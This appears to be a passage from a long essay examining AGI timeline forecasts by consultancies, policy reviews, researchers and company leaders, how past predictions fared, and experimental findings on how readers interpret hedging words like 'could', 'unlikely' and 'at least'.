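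McKinsey doesn't appear to have published a newer date for AGI. Its recent work is about how quickly companies adopt AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In another recent publication, McKinsey calls a forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years "admittedly extreme". A consultancy can study adoption without taking a position on AGI, but readers who find McKinsey's old page may still take the position there as current.

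### What Gartner's "more than 10 years" measures

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, publishes a yearly chart called the Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies. It places each technology on a curve of rising and falling expectations and estimates how many years the technology needs to reach mainstream use, which Gartner calls the "Plateau of Productivity". In 2025 Gartner moved AGI backward on the curve and kept its 2024 estimate of more than 10 years, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (2025).

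This label estimates when AGI will become mainstream, though readers can easily mistake it for a forecast of when AGI will be invented. Companies were already using AI agents in 2025, for example, but Gartner still expected agents to need two to five years to reach the plateau. If somebody built AGI in 2031 and it took five years to become mainstream, Gartner's 2025 label would be correct. The label would also be compatible with Hassabis's two to three years if companies then took most of a decade to adopt AGI.

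Gartner labelled artificial general intelligence "more than 10 years" away in both 2024 and 2025. The label meant after 2034 in the first year and after 2035 in the second, so repeating it postponed the earliest date by a year. If Gartner repeats it every year, that date will never arrive. Gartner does revise other labels. In 2025 it changed the label for "machine customers", software that buys things on behalf of people or organisations, from more than 10 years to between five and ten.

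Gartner (2026) published its latest Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, a separate chart, in October. The public summary covers whether companies know what their AI systems are doing and how much those systems cost, and it doesn't mention AGI. Only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, although more than 60% expected to within two years, and Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. These figures are a good reason to expect slow adoption, but they are weak evidence about the pace of invention, because a company can cancel a project over its cost while the underlying models keep improving.

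### Five views of AGI and a missing middle

Gartner's *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold* offers business leaders five ways to see AGI: as imminent, impossible, unpredictable, irrelevant, or a "vision" that inspires useful work even if nobody achieves it. A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, someone could believe that AGI will arrive in 2028 but consider it irrelevant, because they think a system that solves one hard problem is worth more than one that does a bit of everything.

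Gartner suggests what to watch for under each view. For example, it advises leaders who think AGI is impossible to check whether the hype dies down and advances slow. That test is useful if they also count continued progress against their view. Gartner advises them to reconsider from time to time, but it doesn't say how much progress should change their minds.

In answering "When will we achieve AGI?", Gartner attributes a forecast of 2025 to Sam Altman and one of 2029 to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. It then reports that unnamed "others" think AGI is unlikely before 2050 and may not come by 2100. None of these forecasts falls between 2030 and 2049, yet the 2023 survey's median for HLMI (2047), Ord's median (2038), Erdil's (2040) and the Metaculus forecast from the end of 2024 (2031) all do. A reader could wrongly conclude that experts expect AGI either in the 2020s or not until at least 2050.

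### BCG's wager

BCG, another large consultancy, published advice on AGI in the second half of 2026 without predicting when it would arrive. It reports that some AI leaders expect AGI soon and that others doubt today's language models can lead to it. It tells chief executives that they "cannot really prepare for true AGI", because it would make knowledge work obsolete and no corporate strategy would help. By "true AGI" BCG means AI with "virtuoso-level" ability in everything people can do, a far higher standard than Legg's minimal AGI.

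BCG recommends planning for a "jagged frontier", in which AI remains brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. It gives several reasons this might last. High-quality public text is running out, and reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Models don't learn on the job as employees do, and there may not be enough electricity or chips to train a model that is good at everything. BCG also cites the AAAI survey as evidence that researchers are more conservative than company leaders, but respondents were asked about scaling, not dates.

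BCG then rests its case for ignoring AGI on Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence even if they think it unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. BCG draws an oddly different conclusion, which is to set the most extreme outcome aside and bet on the one where planning makes a difference. McKinsey's 2020 argument, that even a small chance of something enormous deserves attention, is closer to Pascal's.

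BCG's argument is easier to judge with some symbols. Let p be the chance of AGI within the company's planning period. G is what the company gains by preparing for uneven AI if AI stays uneven, and H is what it gains by preparing for AGI if AGI arrives. If it can do only one of these, it should prepare for uneven AI when

(1 − p) × G > p × H

BCG assumes that a company loses nothing by betting on uneven AI, even if AGI arrives. Uneven AI is then the better bet whenever the chance of AGI is below 100%, so the company needs no forecast. If the loss would be a quarter of the gain if AGI doesn't arrive, uneven AI is still the better bet until the chance of AGI reaches 80%. If the loss would equal the gain, the limit falls to 50%, and the date of AGI matters again.

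Whether H is close to zero depends on the definition of AGI. BCG may be right that it is if AGI means a virtuoso at everything, but LEAP sets a much lower threshold, a very good professional at desk work. A company that expected such a system could borrow less, keep more cash or avoid signing a twenty-year office lease. BCG presents a choice between two bets, but most companies can prepare for both futures to some extent.

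BCG adds that governments might restrict access to AGI even if somebody builds it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, but later reversed the order. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 partners whom the government had vetted. Restrictions like these would lengthen the wait for mainstream use, which Gartner's label measures, but would not delay the first AGI.

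KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, uses the term AGI even more loosely. The "Path to AGI" section of its 2026 report is about how companies build AI into their decisions, governance and operations, which they can do whether or not AGI is ever developed.

### Why policy reports prefer scenarios

Policy writers face the same disagreement among experts but usually have longer to plan and more people to protect. In an April 2026 RAND review written mainly for US policymakers, Sarma and colleagues decline to give a date for AGI. They want officials to ask "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" instead of "when will AGI arrive?" They model this approach on military planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

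The review rates how robust various signals are. It rates growth in computing power, investment and the general shift toward earlier forecasts "high", the continuation of scaling laws "medium", and specific predicted dates "low". These ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it is. "High" seems generous for the shift in forecasts, because Sarma and colleagues warn in the same review that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

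A forecast, such as a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, can be scored for accuracy, at least across many such forecasts. A scenario instead describes one way events could go, and it is useful if it helps people find weaknesses in their plans, even if nothing like it ever happens. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, explains that scenario planners look for "robust strategies" that would survive radically different futures.

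Policy writing often includes sentences like "AGI by 2030 cannot be ruled out", which is true whether the chance is 2% or 60%. Such a sentence is mainly useful for answering people who have ruled AGI out, as McKinsey did with "at the very least". "Could plausibly" is only slightly more informative. Sarma and colleagues summarise *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) as saying that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. The words "or earlier" remove the lower limit, and the sentence doesn't give the chance of a date after 2040. Sarma and colleagues cite the paper as an independent assessment that supports their own, although RAND published both.

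### Where the date comes back in

Scenarios let officials make some decisions, but not all, without first settling when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that help whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI. They admit that other measures make sense only on certain timelines. Strict safety requirements in the near future make sense if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers if it isn't.

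To make those decisions, a government has to know roughly how likely each scenario is. The review sorts experts into groups. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think it needs new ideas and expect it in the 2030s or 2040s, though the more sceptical among them expect it in the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early AGI but expect the economy to change much later. Sarma and colleagues attach no probabilities to these positions, so an official can't tell whether the scaling maximalists' view deserves a tenth of the budget or half. In war games that Predd, Chessen and Smith ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

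The range of futures is also narrower than it sounds. Sarma and colleagues say another "AI winter", a long slump in research, is plausible, but they largely assume that current progress will continue. They don't develop a scenario in which progress stalls, though such a scenario would favour waiting.

Sarma and colleagues propose observable triggers for revising plans, such as having officials reconsider the longer timelines once AI can complete software projects that take people several weeks. In November, METR put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, which is less than one 40-hour week. If the horizon keeps doubling at the current rate, it will reach two working weeks around May 2027. Later in the review, however, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as tripwires. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that their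 designers expected to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones.

A footnote in the review calls the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". This is hard to reconcile with the review's warning that many of the recommended preparations may not be ready in time if AGI comes very soon. An agency that needs three years to hire staff and set up a testing laboratory would have the laboratory in time for AGI in 2030, but not in 2027.

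Careful reports can also lose hedges during drafting. Large language models drafted most of the RAND text, and human reviewers had to correct drafts that "overstated the confidence of source claims". The finished summary gives the survey's median of 2047 for HLMI but not its 10% chance by 2027. It also mentions "credible forecasters", including leaders of AI companies, who expect AGI within one to four years. Readers of the summary therefore see the early dates as the opinion of a few people with a commercial interest.

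One clear advantage of policy reports over McKinsey's explainer is that they are updated. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, came out in January 2025. Sarma and colleagues note that it was updated twice that autumn because AI was improving too quickly for a yearly report. A second edition followed in February 2026. By then, McKinsey's "at the very least" had been online for almost two years.

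### Should advisers err on the side of caution?

Consultancies can reasonably tell executives not to plan around AGI. A company that believes every early forecast may spend heavily preparing for AGI that doesn't arrive, or delay useful projects because it expects a better AI to do them next year. Gartner attributes a prediction of AGI in 2025 to Altman, and that year ended without any agreement that AGI existed. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) argues that AI will probably matter about as much as the internet or smartphones, and that the evidence doesn't support claims of mass unemployment, imminent AGI or unprecedented productivity gains. The cancelled projects Gartner describes suggest that getting their money's worth from the AI they already have is a more immediate problem for most companies.

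Sarma and colleagues apply this case to policy. They argue that money spent on speculative futures is not available for present problems, and that rules written too early can favour big companies over start-ups. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. If a possible catastrophe is bad enough, it can also seem to justify almost any amount of precaution.

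These are good arguments for limiting what a company spends on AGI, but they don't show that AGI is far away. The absence of mass unemployment, for instance, is evidence about today's AI and how companies use it. An adviser can recommend concentrating on today's tools and still tell clients there is a real chance of much more powerful AI within ten years. McKinsey's 2024 advice to invest in AI now, train staff and place small bets would have been just as sensible alongside Sutton's forecast.

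Leaving out the chance of an early arrival matters most for decisions that are expensive to reverse. When McKinsey's explainer was published, the 2023 survey implied roughly a 26% chance of HLMI by 2034. At that probability, a precaution that is useful only if HLMI arrives by then is worth taking if it would save the company at least four times its cost. An executive who believes that AGI is "decades away, at the very least" will put the chance at zero and reject the same precaution however little it costs. Such a forecast can also affect more than one company. Sarma and colleagues point out that pessimistic forecasts can reduce investment or encourage complacency, just as optimistic ones attract money and talent.

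"At the very least" is a bolder claim than any of the researchers' median forecasts because it rules out an earlier date, even though it sounds prudent. McKinsey's line about "decades, if not centuries" is 14 words long, and a more cautious summary can be just as short: "Surveyed researchers give human-level AI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047."

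## How earlier forecasts have fared

McKinsey's claim that AGI is at least decades away can't be confirmed before 2044, but the deadlines for many older forecasts have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", which is close to what surveys now call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, but Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* still includes the prediction.

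In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game, now called the Turing test, so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. No program could do that in 2000.

These misses don't show that people are always too optimistic about AGI. Until AGI arrives, a forecast of it can be proved wrong only by its date passing, so every known miss will be an optimistic one, even if the pessimists eventually turn out to be further off. Before then, pessimists can be proved wrong only on smaller milestones. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the one person Keenable lists as too pessimistic, argued that computers couldn't play competent chess, then lost to MIT's MacHack program in 1967.

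### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. One explanation is that such a date is convenient because it is near enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to check soon. It could also be an honest guess by people who think several discoveries are still missing and can't say how long each will take.

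Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and both agreed with her. The correction removes a reason to ignore experts, but it does not show that they predict AI well. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged experts' timelines unreliable and found experts generally overconfident.

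AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* is slightly more favorable, calling such predictions less reliable than many other kinds but possibly still quite informative. It also gives two reasons to expect published dates to be too early: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

Forecasters may still tend to place AGI about twenty years away. The 2023 survey's median forecast for HLMI was 24 years away. In 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) found median forecasts for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, of 21 years away among superforecasters and 24 among experts. All three medians fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range. They could still be right, just as a forecast of "about twenty years" made in 2027 would be right if AGI arrived in 2047.

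A better test of experts needs many forecasts with near deadlines. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* pointed out that its 2016 respondents expected AI to reach many milestones within ten years, so readers would be able to check those forecasts. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander credits the survey's 352 respondents with foreseeing a revolution in AI that everyone else missed.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

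In October 2026, Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
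| 80% time horizon | LEAP medians: 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
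| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that usually take experts hours or days, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd's forecasts for both were higher than most people's but still far too low. Forecasters had already underestimated progress on FrontierMath once. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% at the end of 2024, above the median forecast for the end of 2025.

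Todd blames two mistakes for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast one continued. He also misjudged the shape of the curve that scores follow. While scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. This pattern can't hold near the top, since no score can pass 100%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

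The time-horizon forecast is harder to judge than the others. Todd says AI had already reached the three hours that most people expected by year's end. METR's result in May passed the public's median of three hours but fell slightly short of the experts' and superforecasters' medians. The panel's longer-range answers look more doubtful. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, and the median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Even at METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from May's figure to eight hours in early 2027. Todd's own forecast of six hours for the end of 2026 seemed on track in October.

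*AI 2027*, which many people dismissed as science fiction, did better than most of the more cautious forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* describes, though this estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario. At that pace, about 13 to 16 months of the scenario's events would have happened in its first 18 months. The scenario was somewhat too fast overall, but its revenue projection was much too low. Anthropic earned 1.7 times the amount projected for the leading company. In November, Lifland and colleagues reported a five-month lead over the scenario, but that lead applies only to how much AI speeds up research.

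Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. His forecast of $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd's table of misses is weaker evidence against forecasters than its length suggests. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all measure mathematics or programming, where progress sped up most, so a forecaster who missed that one change would get all three wrong. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and a finding that everyone underestimated AI helps his case. But the scores don't depend on his opinion, and he judges his own forecasts harshly.

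### Twenty-eight years early

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an internal model, that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, and a computer checked it in the programming language Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI had set the model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems a week earlier. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's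 *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October and how human experts unpacked the argument. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean code long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

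With a median of 2054, the researchers gave a solution about a 4% chance of arriving by September 2026, if they thought it equally likely in every year until it came. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That sounds far more hopeful, but on the same assumption it implies only about a 6% chance by September 2026. Todd had given 7% by December 2027, and calls his estimate "woefully off".

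A few people came closer. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should do so at proving theorems by 2030. His audience took this for a joke because he had only two data points, but *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls the estimate conservative. His date looks good today, though his method could just as easily have produced a bad one. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, also predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy".

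Which of these forecasts have been settled depends on how the question was worded. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, and nothing in 2026 has proved them wrong. Torres, in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), describes months of repeated work under an expert's guidance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That easily satisfies LEAP's "substantially assist" but not Metaculus's "independently". The Navier–Stokes proof is a better candidate for independence, but a peer-reviewed journal has yet to publish it. There is also a dispute about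 it. Alpöge and a colleague had spent nearly a year on closely related problems using OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, and OpenAI can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped to improve its models.

### Company leaders' missed deadlines

Of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, four were misses. In the four misses, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years. One version of Keenable's list shows six missed deadlines for Musk.

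AI Forecast Ledger's count of one correct prediction in five sounds much worse than Todd's conclusion that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, but the two measure different things. AI Forecast Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions and marks each one right or wrong, so a forecast that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never does. Todd looked at how late the forecasts were and found that what company leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's 2025 forecast allowed three to six months, at a time when AI's share of code at large technology companies was 25–30%, according to public figures. Five predictions are also too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if they were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

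Some of the verdicts depend on a debatable choice of test. AI Forecast Ledger grades Hinton by the number of American radiologists, which rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That refutes his advice to stop training them, but it doesn't measure whether software reads scans better than they do. The only forecast marked correct is a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at only "at least 16%", while Paul Christiano, who took the other side, had put it at 8%. The gold medal favours Yudkowsky's estimate by about two to one, which is much less impressive than a correct prediction that AI would win.

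### The gaps on McKinsey's list

In a 2024 explainer, McKinsey listed things that AI couldn't yet do, and researchers have since tested some of them. McKinsey said that no AI had passed the Turing test. Two months later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). After five-minute chats, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, above the 30% Turing had asked for, and took real people for people 67% of the time. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges talked to a person and a machine side by side. When the machine was GPT-4.5 playing a human character, they picked it as the person 73% of the time.

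A five-minute Turing test is lenient. Metaculus's version lasts two hours. AI Forecast Ledger still marks a prediction that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029 as "on track" rather than fulfilled.

McKinsey also counted empathy among the missing abilities. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people. McKinsey could fairly say that the gap remains, because choosing the right answer about someone's feelings isn't the same as caring about them. Its point about fine motor skills has held up better, since Ege Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed only in 2027. The explainer may still have been right about March 2024, but a list of gaps supports a date decades away only if the gaps take decades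 to close, and AI closed the gap in conversation within about a year.

### Does a miss on benchmarks carry over to AGI?

Forecasters who predicted benchmark results too late may also be predicting AGI too late, since the same people made both kinds of forecast and probably relied on the same sense of how fast AI improves. The mathematics result is the best evidence for this. In 2024 researchers predicted that AI would produce a proof on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in 2054, but it did so within two years. In 2023 they had predicted that machines would be able to do every task in 2047, so they seem to have thought of such a proof as one of the last things AI would manage.

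The same result can support the opposite conclusion. If researchers misjudged which abilities are hard, great mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, may be easier for AI than they thought, and a proof is weak evidence of how close AI is to running a kitchen or managing a department. Forecasters were also right to expect little effect from AI on GDP and employment, which are closer to what most definitions of AGI are about. This only mildly supports a late date, because economic effects would lag behind the technology even if AGI were close.

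There is also no agreed way to use the error in benchmark forecasts to correct forecasts of HLMI. FrontierMath scores reached the level Todd expected in 2030 in roughly a fifth of the time. Dividing the 2023 survey's 24-year wait for HLMI by five would move its forecast from 2047 to 2028, but benchmark results can't establish where between those dates the truth lies. Forecasters have also had time to adjust, and correcting for the mistakes of 2024 would be excessive if they had already done so themselves. LEAP's time-horizon answers suggest, though, that by spring 2026 they hadn't adjusted enough.

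Sceptics' evidence can go out of date just as quickly. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues partly from AI's poor performance on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The essay's other complaint, that chatbots make elementary mistakes in everyday use, doesn't depend on that score. Unlike most sceptics, the essay gives a date on which readers can check its forecast, provided they agree on what AGI means.

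A forecast that AGI "could" arrive by 2030 is consistent with either outcome, and it can't be scored because it gives no probability. One common way to score a probability is to square its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If 2030 ends without AGI, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.01 and one who gave it 90% scores 0.81. A forecaster who said "could" can claim afterwards to have meant 10%, which scores 0.01, rather than 60%, which scores 0.36.

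A hundred forecasts of 10% can be tested together, because about ten should come true, even though no single one can be proved wrong. Forecasts that something "could" happen can't be tested this way, because they don't give a probability. If Musk had said only that AI could be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, he would have one fewer miss on his record without being any better at forecasting.

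## Experiments on how readers interpret hedging words and ranges

Readers who are told that AGI "could" arrive by 2030 have to guess how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Psychologists have studied such guesses for decades, mostly with sentences from climate, health and intelligence reports. Applying their results to AGI is an inference, but it seems a fair one for common words such as "likely", because the main results recur across fields and languages. AGI forecasts are harder to interpret because people also disagree about what "AGI" means. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, found that readers gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. They suspected that this was partly because the hot nights were less precisely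 defined. If so, "AGI is likely by 2035" may sound more probable than the same claim about a carefully defined system.

### How far apart readers are

In March 1951 US intelligence officers wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, says that he put the chance of an attack at about 65 percent. The head of the State Department's planning staff had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

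Kent drew up a table in which "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. He wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could judge. Some colleagues laughed at the table, and he gave up hope of printing it in the back of every estimate.

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports Wark's later survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 of the policy officers who read their work. He counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people chose a figure within 10 percentage points of the most common answer. "Probably" passed, with 90% of analysts choosing a figure close to 75%. "Could", "might", "possibly" and "serious possibility" all failed, and the most common answer for each of the first three was 50%. The policy officers consistently gave lower numbers than the analysts, as the State Department official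 had in 1951.

Members of the public vary at least as much. Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. In one sentence about past temperatures, a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. In *Lost in translation*, Chinese readers' interpretations varied more than British readers' and were further from the official meanings. A forecast like Hassabis's may therefore change meaning when a Chinese news site reports it, even if the translation is good.

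The IPCC has official definitions for its probability words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, point out that such definitions differ greatly between organisations and that researchers have tested only a few sets of them. "Likely" starts at 66% for the IPCC but at 55% in the US intelligence standard. A consultancy's briefing that calls AGI "likely" by some date usually gives readers no definition of the word.

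The obvious remedy for misread hedging words is to print the number, and where it is printed matters. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. For each sentence, people gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer meant. The researchers then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official range for the phrase. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

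| How readers could see the official numbers | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By moving the mouse over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had a link or a pop-up used it, so a glossary at the back of a report will do little good. Putting numbers in the sentence helped less in the Illinois experiment, where it cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The IPCC's scale may partly explain this, because its "likely" covers everything above 66%, including all of "very likely", while the intelligence categories don't overlap.

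### Why "unlikely" is harder to read than "likely"

Readers disagree more about negative phrases than positive ones. Wintle and colleagues found that best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". In Illinois, the median estimate among readers who saw no numbers was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The sentences they read may partly explain this, because Budescu and colleagues had reworded a few into double negatives to balance their experiment. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent.

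Positive and negative phrases also lead people to think of different reasons. People explain why an outcome is "possible" by giving reasons it might happen, and why it is "uncertain" by giving reasons it might not. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, calls this property directionality and describes an experiment in which it changed people's advice to a migraine patient considering a new treatment. Nearly all participants recommended the treatment when it had "some possibility" of helping, but only a third did when it was "quite uncertain" to help, although people took both phrases to mean a chance of about 30–35%. When the chance was given only as a number, 58% recommended it.

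A report could describe the same forecast as "There is some possibility of AGI by 2030" or "it is quite uncertain whether AGI will arrive by 2030", and the choice of wording could lead to different decisions. An executive might set up a working group after reading the first version but put it off until next year after reading the second.

Whether a hedge points toward an event or away from it also affects who gets credit afterwards. In the lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) recalled asking people about two forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when he told another group that the price had reached $20, two thirds said the first forecaster had been more right. If AGI arrives in 2030, people may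 likewise give more credit to someone who called it "possible" than to someone who called it "not certain", even if the second person thought it more likely.

"Unlikely" can also mislead readers about how far experts agree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) found, in eight experiments with 4,150 participants, that people saw less scientific consensus behind an outcome described as "unlikely" than behind one with "a small probability". Euronews (2025), reporting on the research, explained that people also use negative phrases like this in conversation to disagree or express doubt. A reader told that AGI is "unlikely" before 2030 might conclude that experts disagree, even if they all gave it a 10% chance.

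### What "at least", "more than" and "could" suggest

Taken literally, "at least 1.5 degrees" of warming means 1.5 degrees or more. Teigen argues that listeners expect a figure close to the minimum, such as 1.7, because a speaker who expected far more would have named a higher minimum. This follows from philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people in conversation give as much information as the listener needs. In *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions* (2012), Cummins, Sauerland and Solt argue that "more than" and "at least" can also imply an upper limit, which depends on how coarse the scale is. If people think about AGI timelines in multiples of ten years, "at least ten years" implies fewer than twenty.

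Someone who reads in December 2026 that AGI is "at least ten years" away would therefore probably expect it between 2036 and 2046. But the forecaster might have meant 2070 and chosen ten years only as a safe minimum.

"At least ten years" also conveys that the speaker considers AGI a long way off. Similarly, if a product costs between $100 and $150, "at least $100" makes it sound expensive, while "less than $150" makes it sound affordable. Gartner's label, "more than 10 years", has much the same effect, though it excludes ten itself. However, Teigen considers "more than" fairly neutral because people use it so often, sometimes just to round a number.

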